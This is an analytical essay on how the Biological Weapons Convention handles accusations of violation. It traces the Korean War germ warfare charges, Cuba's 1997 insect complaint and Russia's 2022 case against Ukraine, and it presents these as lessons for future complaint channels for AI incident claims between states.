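# Arms treaty complaints as political accusation: Russia's 2022 case against Ukraine and what it implies for AI incident claims between states

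## How the Biological Weapons Convention deals with suspected violations

On 2 November 2022 the United Nations Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry into its claim that Ukraine was carrying out military biological work with American support. Two members voted in favour, three against, and ten abstained. Russia was the first state to bring a complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that outlaws germ weapons.

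Governments now also accuse one another over artificial intelligence. An AI incident claim is a state's public or formal assertion that another state, or a firm under that state's jurisdiction, misused an AI system or broke an AI safety rule. There is no settled procedure for handling such claims. Proposals for one amount to a complaint channel, meaning any agreed procedure by which one state can formally accuse another of breaking a rule and ask for a response or an inquiry. It is unclear whether such a channel would separate true claims from false ones or collect accusations and denials that nobody can check, as in 2022, and how far that depends on its design. States have some fifty years of experience with the BWC's complaint channel, which has no inspectors behind it and covers a field where most of the work is peaceful.

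### A ban that turns on purpose

The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It has 189 members and four further signatories, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, members undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. It does not list forbidden germs or set numerical limits on quantities. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a 2021 introductory note for the UN's legal library, calls the Article I test a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion.

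The drafters had a good reason for this approach, because a laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines needs anthrax. The disarmament specialist Zanders (2018) recounts in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* that British officials, who first proposed the treaty in 1968, wanted to control such work without hampering legitimate research and commerce. But nobody can tell what germs are for just by finding them in a laboratory freezer. Each member judges for itself which germs it needs for peaceful work and in what quantities, and research into defences against germ weapons is lawful.

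Foreign funding makes suspected violations even harder to judge. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X encourages them to exchange equipment, materials and know-how for peaceful ends. When one government pays for another's plague laboratory, the payment is either a breach or the kind of cooperation the treaty encourages, depending on what the laboratory is for. The same documents can be used to support either reading. The UN Security Council's *9180th meeting* (2022), the official record of the November vote, shows that Norway's delegate said the documents Russia had annexed to its complaint strongly suggested a legitimate peaceful purpose.

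### No inspectors, and declarations that nobody checks

Other treaties of the period included some means of checking compliance. Tuzmukhamedov lists the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency; the Latin American nuclear-free zone, which has its own agency; and the Soviet-American missile agreements, whose parties monitored each other with satellites and radar. The BWC has nothing comparable. Zanders writes that the United States at first told Britain it would attack any proposal for a treaty without verification, but that by 1971 Western governments considered a germ weapons ban largely unverifiable and preferred to go ahead without verification. The Soviet Union disliked intrusive inspection in any case.

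Members tried to repair the omission in the 1990s. A negotiating group produced a draft protocol in 2001 with compulsory annual declarations of biodefence facilities, visits to randomly selected sites, and investigations by an independent body when one member accused another. The United States took part in the talks but rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and twenty years later members were still asking for them to resume. China and Russia did so in a joint statement quoted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

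The American objection had some force. Whether a site complies with the convention depends on the purpose of its work, and a visitor can count the fermenters without learning what they are for. But the draft would have given a wrongly accused state a report by outsiders to cite in its defence, which it still lacks.

Members of the convention are expected to submit annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, which date from 1986. These cover research centres and high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work. The commitment is political rather than legal, and only 99 of the then 184 members submitted a declaration in 2022, according to *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023). No joint body analyses the declarations, and outsiders can read one only if the government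 that submitted it agrees to publish it. A declaration is therefore of limited use to an accused state. When UN disarmament officials told the Security Council in 2022 that they knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine, Russia replied that they were relying on Ukraine's own declarations and could not verify them. The reply was self-serving, but the officials acknowledged that they had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate.

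### Article V: the duty to consult

A member with a concern can begin with Article V, which requires members "to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" that arise over the treaty's objective or application. "Any problems" is broad enough to let a member raise a question without alleging a breach, and the parties need not tell anyone else what they discussed. The article also allows them to consult through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations", but it does not name any.

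The drafters took that phrase from a verification clause in the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor. The clause lets any party check on another by its own means, with help from a third party, or through those same UN procedures. Zanders compares the two texts and shows that the BWC's negotiators copied the procedures but left out the right to check.

In 1972 the international lawyer Jozef Goldblat wrote that direct consultation is "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations" and "inoperative" when the countries accusing each other are at war or do not cooperate for some other reason. Egypt had raised much the same doubt during the negotiations in June 1971, and Pakistan had agreed. Goldblat did not expect the BWC's reference to UN procedures to help either. It could hardly mean the Security Council, since any UN member can already take a threat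 to peace there and later articles of the BWC give the Council its own role. Other UN bodies, including the Secretary-General, would need a specific mandate before they could act.

This is a strong objection to using Article V to settle accusations. It is a weaker objection to using it to clear up misunderstandings between states that distrust each other but still talk. Diplomatic notes and quiet bilateral meetings can do that, and many pairs of states are neither friends nor at war.

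Members have since tried to make the article more specific at the conferences that review the treaty about every five years. They agreed on consultative meetings of experts in 1980, and in 1986 and 1991 they worked out the procedure for what is now the formal consultative meeting. Any member can request one from the treaty's depositaries, the three governments that keep its official papers: Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All members may attend, and they have agreed that an accused state should give a specific and timely answer. But the meeting reaches conclusions only by consensus, so either the accuser or the accused can block them. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022), a commentary also by Zanders, treats this as a fundamental flaw and proposes a qualified majority instead. That could end the deadlock, but the commentary concedes that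 such a vote would express a collective political judgement and could not establish a fact.

### Article VI: the complaint

Under Article VI, any member that "finds that any other State Party is acting in breach of obligations" under the treaty may lodge a complaint with the Security Council. No rule requires it to try Article V first. The complaint "should include all possible evidence confirming its validity", along with a request that the Council consider it. Members also promise to cooperate in "any investigation which the Security Council may initiate", and the Council is to inform them of the results.

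The Convention requires certainty from the accuser but does not require the Security Council to investigate. A state may lodge a complaint if it "finds" that another "is acting" in breach, where the drafters could have written "suspects" and "may be acting". The Council, by contrast, "may initiate" an investigation. Zanders calls the discrepancy striking. A government must declare itself certain before anyone has investigated, so one with an honest but incomplete suspicion must either overstate its case or stay with Article V. The wording does not stop a government acting in bad faith, which can simply claim to be certain.

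Article VI says a complaint should include "all possible evidence", but it sets no standard for that evidence. Members have never agreed on whether it must show that a breach is conceivable, likely or beyond doubt, or whether it can consist of the accuser's own reading of someone else's papers. The word "should" even leaves it unclear whether a complaint with no evidence would be invalid. In the November 2022 debate, as the UN Security Council recorded it, two countries used terms that do not appear in the article. Mexico asked for "credible evidence", which it took to be a condition in Article VI, and Norway found that Russia had not shown "probable cause", a term from criminal procedure.

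The treaty's members never agreed on what an investigation would involve. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the UN Security Council in October 2022 that the treaty gives no guidance on investigations and that members had developed no procedures of their own, as Arms Control Law reports. This leaves open who appoints the investigators, whether they may include the accuser's nationals, which sites they may enter and when they must report. Once a complaint is with the Council, the treaty's other members have no further control over it, and Article VI provides no way to return it to them if the Council fails to resolve it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has its own organisation, with inspectors and governing bodies that must act on a complaint.

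### The inquiry that Britain wanted

Britain had proposed a fuller scheme to the negotiators. Its working paper of August 1968 proposed a body of experts, under UN auspices, to investigate any allegation that appeared to establish a prima facie case, one strong enough on its face to need an answer. Under the more detailed British draft treaty of July 1969, a state that believed itself the victim of a biological attack could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay and report to the Security Council. A state that suspected another of making or keeping germ weapons would have to complain to the Council, which could then ask the Secretary-General to investigate. The British minister Fred Mulley explained the difference by saying that a victim would open its own territory to investigators, whereas a state accused of secret production might well keep them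 out.

In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a different text, which became the basis of the BWC. It banned possession and left the use of germ weapons to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Dropping the ban on use also removed the victim's complaint and the automatic inquiry. States could still submit a complaint to the Security Council "for its consideration". The negotiating records collected by Zanders show that several delegations disliked this arrangement. Nigeria warned that a permanent member of the Council could use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. The Netherlands wanted experts to establish the facts before the Council became involved, and wanted the Council involved only if the complaining state wished, so that complaints would not turn political at an early stage. Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Sweden also favoured separating the fact-finding from the judgement.

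In August 1971 the British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, warned that a state might accuse another of breaking the production ban without being able to support the charge, and that "recriminations and a hostile atmosphere might easily be engendered". Evidence of an attack is on the victim's own soil, where investigators can examine it, but evidence of forbidden production is in the accused country, so the accuser has to argue from outside. Hainworth wanted the treaty to reduce the opportunities for false accusation. The final text kept complaints about production and dropped complaints about attacks, which investigators could most easily have checked.

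The 1969 British draft came with a companion resolution for the Security Council to adopt, so that arrangements for an inquiry would exist before anyone complained. Hungary, Mongolia and Poland proposed a shorter version in 1971. Fifteen days after the treaty opened for signature, Kulaga, Crowe and Mojsov (1972), in *Letter dated 25 April 1972*, asked the Council on behalf of Poland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia to meet and consider such a resolution. It would have declared the Council ready to take up any Article VI complaint immediately, "to take all necessary measures for the investigation of a complaint" and to inform the treaty's members of the results. The Council adopted no such resolution, and the idea lapsed.

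It is hard to say how much was lost. Zanders reads the 1969 version as a way to stop permanent members from using the veto. The 1972 text does not mention the veto, and a declaration of readiness does not commit a government to vote for a particular inquiry. Still, the declaration would have been a somewhat firmer commitment than "may initiate", and a government that blocked an investigation would have had to justify going against its own earlier declaration.

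### The Council's vote and the Secretary-General's Mechanism

Complaints are currently subject to the Security Council's ordinary voting rules. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against by a permanent member, which would be a veto. An abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, and procedural decisions need only nine votes from any members. As long as the Council treats an inquiry as a matter of substance, it cannot investigate a permanent member, or an ally that member chooses to protect, without that member's acquiescence. Even if no permanent member objects, a small state with a sound case against another small state still has to find nine governments willing to vote for an inquiry.

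The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons without a Security Council vote. This procedure, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, grew out of the chemical attacks of the Iran–Iraq War, and both the General Assembly and the Security Council endorsed it in the 1980s. It is close to what Britain had proposed in 1969 for the victims of an attack. It covers only alleged use, so a government that suspects its neighbour of developing or storing biological weapons cannot invoke it, however good its evidence.

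A UN investigation can fail for lack of access even when the allegation is one the mechanism covers. The team needs the consent of the state whose territory it enters, and that state may not control the area. In March 1988 investigators could not travel to Halabja, an Iraqi city that Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons, because Iranian forces held it. Russia's 2022 complaint raised the same difficulty, because Russia said it had found the documents it cited in laboratories in occupied parts of Ukraine. But as Zanders notes, the mechanism was unavailable for a simpler reason, because Russia had not alleged that anyone used a biological weapon.

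## Two earlier germ warfare accusations: Korea in 1952 and Cuba in 1997

Two well-documented accusations against the United States preceded Russia's complaint. In 1952, before the BWC existed, China, North Korea and the Soviet Union alleged that American aircraft were spreading disease in the Korean War. In 1997 Cuba alleged that an American aircraft had released crop pests over the island, and it became the first country to call a formal consultative meeting under the treaty. Both alleged that biological weapons had been used, the kind of accusation that investigators can most easily check, but no independent investigator examined the evidence on site in either case.

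### The Korean War charge

North Korea made its first charge in May 1951, when its foreign minister told the Security Council that the United States had spread smallpox the previous winter. A much larger campaign began on 22 February 1952, when North Korea claimed that American aircraft had dropped insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, endorsed the charge two days later. On 8 March he added that 448 aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects over north-east China on 68 occasions in under a week. The Soviet Union, the only one of the three accusers with a seat at the United Nations, pressed the case there.

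The charge did not sound absurd at the time. The historian Weathersby points out in *Deceiving the Deceivers* that Japan had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War and that the United States had shielded the Japanese officers responsible. Epidemics were also widespread in Manchuria.

As evidence, the accusers offered photographs, microscope slides, insects found on snow, plague-infected voles, metal containers of a type used for dropping leaflets, and confessions from about 25 captured American airmen. *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War*, by the biological weapons scholar Leitenberg (2019), gives several reasons to doubt this evidence. Every disease the accusers named already occurred in the region, and insects dropped in a Manchurian winter would freeze. China alleged 955 sorties over its north-east in about a month, but neither it nor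 North Korea claimed to have shot down an aircraft carrying germs. The airmen withdrew their confessions once they were home. The United States made no biological munitions between 1945 and the end of 1951, and the first agent it produced after that was a wheat disease.

The accusers also had their own investigators. A Soviet-aligned lawyers' association toured North Korea and China in March 1952 and reported 22 incidents. That summer the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation, sent a scientific commission under Joseph Needham, a British scientist and Marxist who had earlier taken part in an inquiry into Japanese germ warfare in China. The commission's 669-page report endorsed the charge and listed 50 incidents, none of them among the lawyers' 22. The commission did no fieldwork. A Chinese government body had gathered the samples and testimony and presented them to the visitors.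 According to Leitenberg, when Needham was later asked what proof there was that the plague samples came from the voles, he replied, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists."

### The Red Cross proposal and the Soviet vetoes

On 4 March 1952 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, denied the charge and asked the accusers to admit the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Red Cross proposed a team of three Swiss, two Indians and a Pakistani. It wrote to China and North Korea several times, received no direct reply, and gave up on 30 April. The two governments also turned down an offer from the World Health Organization to help fight the epidemics. China claimed that such visits would serve only to find out how well the germ weapons had worked.

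The dispute reached the Security Council in June. The Soviet representative, Yakov Malik, proposed that all states ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the United States had not done. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, the American delegation wanted to seize the initiative and submitted its own draft two days later, on 20 June. The draft, issued as the UN Security Council's *Question of Request for Investigation of Alleged Bacteriological Warfare* (1952), asked the Red Cross to investigate with scientists it chose. It called on all the authorities concerned to allow "the right of entry to, and free movement in" any areas the investigators needed.

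On 3 July the Soviet Union vetoed the draft, which the other ten members of the Council had supported (SCProcedure, *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments*, 2025). The United States immediately introduced a second draft, under which the Council would have concluded that, because the accusers refused an impartial investigation, the charges "must be presumed to be without substance and false". On 9 July nine members voted for this draft, Pakistan abstained, and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

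Before the second vote, the British representative, Gladwyn Jebb, conceded that nobody could offer "absolute proof of the falsity of these accusations" without an investigation on the spot, but he still thought it fair to presume them false (UN Security Council, *Five Hundred and Ninetieth Meeting*, 1952).

It was not obviously fair, because a government at war has reasons to keep foreigners away from its rear areas even when it is telling the truth. The forces that China and North Korea accused were fighting under the UN flag, so a body reporting to the Security Council was hardly neutral from their point of view, and the Council had refused to invite either government to the debate. Jebb answered part of this by saying that the International Court of Justice could appoint a commission, or its members could come from countries that everybody accepted as impartial, and that the Soviet Union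 had suggested nothing of the kind. In April 1953 the General Assembly voted by 51 to 5, with 4 abstentions, for a commission drawn from Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, Sweden and Uruguay. China and North Korea would not cooperate with that one either. By then the accusers had refused every investigator they had not chosen themselves, which is more significant than a single refusal, since that alone would prove little.

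In Korea, the self-described victims kept investigators out and their ally vetoed the inquiry, while the accused government asked for one. Fred Mulley later assumed that a victim would admit investigators, which was not true in this case. Rules that stop an accused state from obstructing an inquiry would have made no difference.

The United States could still have done more to answer the charge. Leitenberg argues that scientists outside China and North Korea could have compiled pre-war disease records, mapped where the insects normally live and taken samples in South Korea. This would have given governments evidence to answer Needham's 669-page report, though it would not have settled the matter. The American government produced no such study and relied on denials and calls for an inquiry. In September 1952 Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, told the prime minister that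 the evidence was "nonsense from a scientific point of view", but Britain did not publish a report saying so.

### What the Soviet documents revealed

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents about the affair. Most date from the weeks after Stalin's death in March 1953, when the security chief Lavrentii Beria collected statements from officials who had served in North Korea. One of them, Glukhov, who had advised the North Korean ministry of public security, wrote that the North Koreans, "with the assistance of our advisers, created false areas of exposure" and wanted cholera bacteria taken from corpses in China. Soviet advisers then set off explosions near the visiting scientists to frighten them into leaving. The Soviet ambassador, Razuvaev, said that Soviet advisers and North Korean officials had checked the first Chinese reports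 and failed to confirm them, and that Kim Il Sung knew this before North Korea published its charge.

On 2 May 1953 the Soviet leadership approved a message telling Mao Zedong that Moscow had been "misled", that the accusations were fictitious and that the campaign should stop. By then, all three governments had largely dropped the subject.

Weathersby does not believe that Moscow had been misled. As soon as Acheson called for a Red Cross inquiry in March 1952, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked officials how the Geneva Conventions dealt with such inquiries, so that North Korea would have a way to refuse one. But Weathersby thinks the charge may have started as a mistake. Soviet advisers had warned Chinese commanders to expect germ weapons, and when disease broke out, the commanders blamed the American planes overhead. Mao and Zhou ordered laboratory tests but apparently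 denounced the United States before the results came in. When Mao learned that the reports were wrong, the campaign was too useful at home and abroad to give up. If this reconstruction is right, the accusers were sincere at first but later kept up a charge they knew was false.

Weathersby considers the documents credible despite their weaknesses, because their details fit other records and the whole Soviet leadership acted on them despite some diplomatic damage. The Russian Presidential Archive allowed no photocopies, so somebody copied the documents by hand and typed them up later, and the typed copies carry no seals, signatures or archive references. Beria was also using the documents to ruin a rival, the former security minister Semen Ignatiev, and Soviet security officials were practised at extracting false testimony.

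People who still defend the charge focus on these weaknesses. *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'*, an essay on a York University website, objects that an unidentified source gave the papers to a journalist from a right-wing newspaper. *On the Biological Warfare "Hoax" Thesis* treats the papers with similar suspicion. The Libertarian Institute's *The Long-suppressed Korean War Report on U.S. Use of Biological Weapons*, which accompanied a release of the Needham commission's report, calls them "purported" letters.

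This was a reasonable objection in 1998, but it is much weaker now because the case for fabrication no longer depends on the twelve Soviet documents alone. Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, presents two more Soviet documents that authenticate the first twelve, along with a memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health division in Korea and called the affair a "false alarm". In 2002, American and Chinese researchers analysed some 200 anthrax samples from Chinese collections, including samples that China had attributed to American attacks, and found only native Chinese strains. China and North Korea still maintained the charge in 2016, North Korea more loudly. By then one Chinese military historian, Qu Aiguo, had retreated from asserting that the Americans used germ weapons to writing that "we cannot deny" it.

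### Cuba's complaint about an insect pest

The Cuban case began with a flight that both sides agreed had taken place. On 21 October 1996 an American government crop-spraying plane crossed Cuba with permission, on its way to Colombia to help destroy drug crops. Down To Earth's *Insect attack* (1997) reported that Cuba later told the UN the plane had repeatedly released a "white or greyish cloud" over its territory. On 18 December Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny sap-sucking insect that damages vegetables, beneath the plane's route in Matanzas province. By the following summer it had infested an estimated 9,000 hectares of crops, according to *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a bulletin from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO).

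Cuba complained to the United States on 26 December and asked for an explanation. The Americans replied in February 1997 that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner flying below and had switched on a smoke generator to mark the plane's position. Zanders's *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022), published as Russia's own consultative meeting approached, gives the fullest account of what followed. At the end of March Cuba informed the UN Secretary-General and asked the UN's food and agriculture agency for help against the pest. It set out its accusation in a note to the Secretary-General on 28 April, and the US State Department dismissed the accusation as "deliberate disinformation". Cuba took the matter to the UN Disarmament Commission in May, without result. On 30 June it asked Russia, as one of the treaty's depositaries, to convene a formal consultative meeting.

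It was unclear whether the treaty covered Cuba's complaint. The BWC applies to germs and toxins, but its text does not mention insects that do damage by feeding. Britain's 1969 draft had referred to "infection or infestation", but that wording was dropped along with the ban on use. Some governments had reservations about this but agreed to hear the complaint while leaving the legal question open. The United States could have objected on the same ground but went along with the hearing.

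### The August meeting and the December letter

The members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997, chaired by the British ambassador Ian Soutar. The United Nations' official account, the *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), lists 81 participating members. They seem to have discussed the substance only on the first day. Cuba and the United States made statements and then added to them, and other delegations commented. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States opposed this, saying it had already supplied the facts, and the meeting took the request no further.

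Only the bureau met on the second day. It consisted of Soutar and six vice-chairs from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, and it reported back on the third afternoon. Some members thought there had been too little time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding the meeting had itself fulfilled the duty to consult. The report includes both opinions but no conclusion about the insects.

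According to a Voice of America story on the Federation of American Scientists website, Soutar told reporters that a plane had crossed Cuba and there was an infestation, but the meeting had not been able to establish "a formal, causal link between the two events". A British farming magazine reported this under the headline *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997), although the meeting had not dismissed them.

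Members had until 27 September to send in written observations, including comments from their own technical experts. Twelve did, and Cuba and the United States responded. The bureau met three more times. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all members that, because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time, "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He added that the consultation had met the requirements of Article V impartially and transparently. He also urged members to finish negotiating the verification protocol, but those negotiations collapsed in 2001.

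### The tests that neither side sought

Soutar's explanation is only partly convincing. The subject was complex, and almost a year had passed since Cuba first noticed the insects. But several fairly ordinary tests could have narrowed the question, and neither government asked for them.

An independent genetic analysis of the insects would probably have been the most useful evidence. *Thrips palmi* comes from Asia and was already present in Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, as Green Left's *US wages biological war on Cuba* mentions in an article otherwise sympathetic to Cuba. If the Cuban insects had matched those on the neighbouring islands, natural spread or an infested shipment would have been more likely. A match with a distant population would have strengthened Cuba's case. Neither result would have been proof, since an attacker could collect insects in Jamaica and a trader could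 import them from Asia. Cuba's main argument was about timing. Its pest control centre estimated that the insects had gone through three or four generations since October, which fits an arrival at about the time of the flight but does not show that the plane released them.

The aircraft could also have been tested. According to The Trench, Cuba does not seem to have challenged the United States to prove that the plane's spraying system could not disperse insects or their eggs, and the Americans did not raise the matter themselves. A test showing that the system could not do this would have badly damaged the accusation, but one showing that it could would have established only that such an attack was possible.

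Either government could also have sought an international investigation, but the United States did not ask for one in Cuba. Cuba did not turn to the Secretary-General's Mechanism, although it was alleging that a biological weapon had been used and could have offered access to its own fields. The meeting could have requested specialised assistance under Article V and did not. The reasons are unclear. Each government may have feared an unfavourable result, or both may have preferred to continue an argument that neither could lose.

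### Why consensus could not produce a finding

Even clear test results might not have led to a finding, because members work by consensus at a formal consultative meeting, and both the accuser and the accused take part. A vote was possible in principle. The Trench notes that the 1991 review conference had referred members to the review conferences' own rules of procedure for cases where consensus was lacking. Those rules allow a two-thirds vote once efforts to reach consensus have failed, but the 1997 report records no vote. Under consensus, the meeting could not conclude that the United States had released the insects without American consent, or that it had not without Cuban consent. Both could accept only wording that left their positions intact. The meeting would therefore have ended in much the same way whether the charge was true, false or impossible to prove, so an outsider cannot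 tell from the report which it was.

If genetic tests had traced the insects to Jamaica, Cuba might have accepted the result and withdrawn the charge, and the meeting could have recorded that by consensus. But the two governments would then have settled the dispute themselves. A finding that either government opposed would have required a vote, which would have recorded only what most governments believed had happened to the crops.

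Members partly got around the deadlock by passing the matter to the bureau, which included neither Cuba nor the United States. In principle, the bureau could have reported a view that one of them disliked. However, it was instructed to consult on the basis of what the two governments had presented and what other members chose to send in, and it had no investigators or samples. Excluding the disputing states helps only if the remaining members can establish the facts.

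Cuba then dropped the matter. It did not contest the American objection to an investigation or lodge an Article VI complaint with the Security Council, where the United States could have vetoed any inquiry. According to The Trench's article, the meeting "functioned well as a conflict management process" even though it resolved nothing. That seems fair, since Cuba had obtained a hearing in front of 81 governments and the United States had answered in public without having to admit anything. The accusation also concerned a single flight, so once both governments had given their accounts, they had little left to argue about without new evidence. Russia's accusations in 2022, by contrast, covered years of work at many laboratories, and Russia made them while at war with one of the countries it accused.

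## Russia's allegations and the consultations of September 2022

Russia's accusation concerned a programme that had run in Ukraine for seventeen years. The American and Ukrainian governments described it as a way to keep dangerous germs out of weapons. Russia alleged that it was a weapons programme, based on the same laboratories and often the same documents.

### What the American money paid for

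When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left a large biological weapons industry scattered across the new states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022), a briefing for American legislators, the Russian military abandoned sites in the other republics, and many local governments did not know the sites existed or what they held. A decade later the sites had little security, many were in disrepair, and expert staff had left for lack of money. The United States began paying to secure Soviet weapons in 1991, under its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, and Congress added funds for biology in the late 1990s. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which manages this work, secures collections of germs, trains staff and equips laboratories to detect and report outbreaks.

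Russia once took part in such work. In 1994 it joined the European Union, Japan and the United States in setting up a centre in Moscow that gave former weapons scientists civilian research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Zanders writes that Russia turned against these projects by the end of the 2000s, and in 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the centre. Some joint biological work continued until Russia ended it in 2014, a point the American delegation made in Geneva (Quinn 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*).

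The work in Ukraine is based on an agreement that the Pentagon and the Ukrainian health ministry signed on 29 August 2005. Barack Obama, then a senator, toured the health building in Kyiv where officials signed it and saw viruses stored behind thin padlocks or no lock at all. DTRA counts 46 laboratories, facilities and diagnostic sites it has supported for the health and agriculture ministries, along with three mobile laboratories for the defence ministry. It denies paying for any "gain of function" research, experiments that make a germ more infectious or more deadly. The laboratories keep live germs. The US Department of Defense's *The Department of Defense's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* explains that health laboratories around the world do so to confirm outbreaks.

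The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), one of the papers Russia submitted in Geneva, points to some terms of the agreement that look odd in a public health project. Under these terms, Ukraine keeps its dangerous germs at laboratories that the Pentagon assists and passes copies of strains to the United States. Pentagon representatives may take part in everything done under the agreement, and the parties may restrict information about the results. The Pentagon's budget request also gives the programme a military purpose, to detect diseases that could affect American and allied forces.

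Another government could fairly ask why the US military was paying for Ukraine's disease laboratories. It did so mostly for historical reasons. The programme began as a way of dealing with Soviet weapons, and the Pentagon already had the money and the mandate. The terms were public by 2005, when the Arms Control Association reported that Ukraine would share germ samples with American laboratories.

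### The same charge against Georgia

Russia had already made this accusation against Georgia. Zanders traces the campaign to early 2008, a few months before Russia invaded Georgia. It intensified in 2011, when an American-funded reference laboratory opened outside Tbilisi. Georgia later named it the Lugar Center, after Richard Lugar, the American senator who sponsored the threat reduction programme. A March 2011 blog post linked the laboratory to biological weapons, and in April 2012 the head of Russia's public health agency accused Georgia of sabotaging Russia with swine fever.

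Georgia responded by letting foreign experts visit the Lugar Center, and in 2018 it reported on the visit jointly with Germany to the BWC's members. The visit may have reassured other governments, but Russia continued its accusations.

The Ukrainian version appeared online in October 2013, in an article about a laboratory under construction near Merefa, outside Kharkiv. Its author claimed that the Pentagon was collecting other countries' germs for a weapons programme. An article of November 2014 added that American-funded laboratories were encircling Russia. The Bulgarian blogger Dilyana Gaytandzhieva later published copies of documents that Russia would use in 2022. Zanders thinks some of them may have come from a laboratory in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. By the time Russia announced in March 2022 that its troops had uncovered a secret programme, the story was more than eight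 years old and some of the evidence was already online.

In October 2021, the Russian and Chinese foreign ministers jointly expressed "serious concerns" about more than 200 American laboratories abroad, according to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing from the Bioweapons Disinformation Monitor project.

### Destroyed germs and three Council meetings

On 6 March 2022, ten days into the invasion, Russia announced on Twitter that it had found signs of an "emergency clean-up" of a military biological programme. Ukrainian laboratories had been destroying germs, as the World Health Organization (WHO) had advised, in case shelling or untrained soldiers released them. A Russian military spokesman claimed that the United States had ordered the destruction, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine Briefing* (2022).

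On 8 March the American diplomat Victoria Nuland told a Senate committee that Ukraine had biological research laboratories and that she worried Russian forces might seize them. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) presents her worry as a possible sign of undercover research.

Scientists would destroy their samples whether they were hiding a weapons programme or trying to prevent an accident, so the destruction proves little by itself. The WHO's advice is enough to explain it, and the invasion had made an accident a real danger. But the destruction also meant Ukraine would have had less to show an inspector if one had come.

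Russia made its most lurid charges early. On 10 March the Russian defence ministry accused the United States of supporting research in Ukraine and Georgia into germs that would attack particular ethnic groups. The next day Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that at least 30 Ukrainian laboratories were using synthetic biology to make plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous. He also said Ukraine had sent blood serum from Slavic people to an American army institute. Neither of the question papers Russia had sent the United States by September mentioned ethnic weapons.

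The Council met on the subject on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. Zanders's chronology dates the first meeting to 13 March, but UN Security Council records give the 11th. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the first meeting that the UN knew of no weapons programme, and she encouraged the treaty's members to use Articles V and VI. According to the United Nations summary of the debate, Nebenzia claimed in his opening statement that the Pentagon had told Ukraine to blame Russia for any chemical incident. The American ambassador, who spoke after him, warned that Russia might be planning a chemical or biological attack of its own. Several members called the 18 March meeting a "charade", according to the United Nations.

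Russia also used the charge to justify the war. On 16 March President Vladimir Putin claimed that Ukraine had been creating components of biological weapons close to Russia and that this had forced him to act. Nebenzia told the Council in May that only the invasion had stopped the work. The American representative, Kenneth Ward, quoted both statements back to Russia in a speech that November (Ward, 2022, *Right of Reply*). A government that has given an accusation as a reason for an invasion cannot easily withdraw the accusation, even if it receives good answers.

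### The note of 13 June

Members generally regard Article V as the place to discuss a problem before anyone takes it to the Security Council. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* argues that Russia reversed this order. The treaty allows that, but it meant that Russia had presented its conclusions to the Council three times before using the treaty to question the accused governments.

On 13 June Russia sent the United States a note and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on 23 June that the note contained no "actual questions", only assertions about documents, and that the attached copies were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused five days later, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted the United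 States before June, or Ukraine at all.

Asking for better copies can be a stalling tactic. Russia could have tested whether this request was one by sending the copies, which would have taken about a month, but it chose not to.

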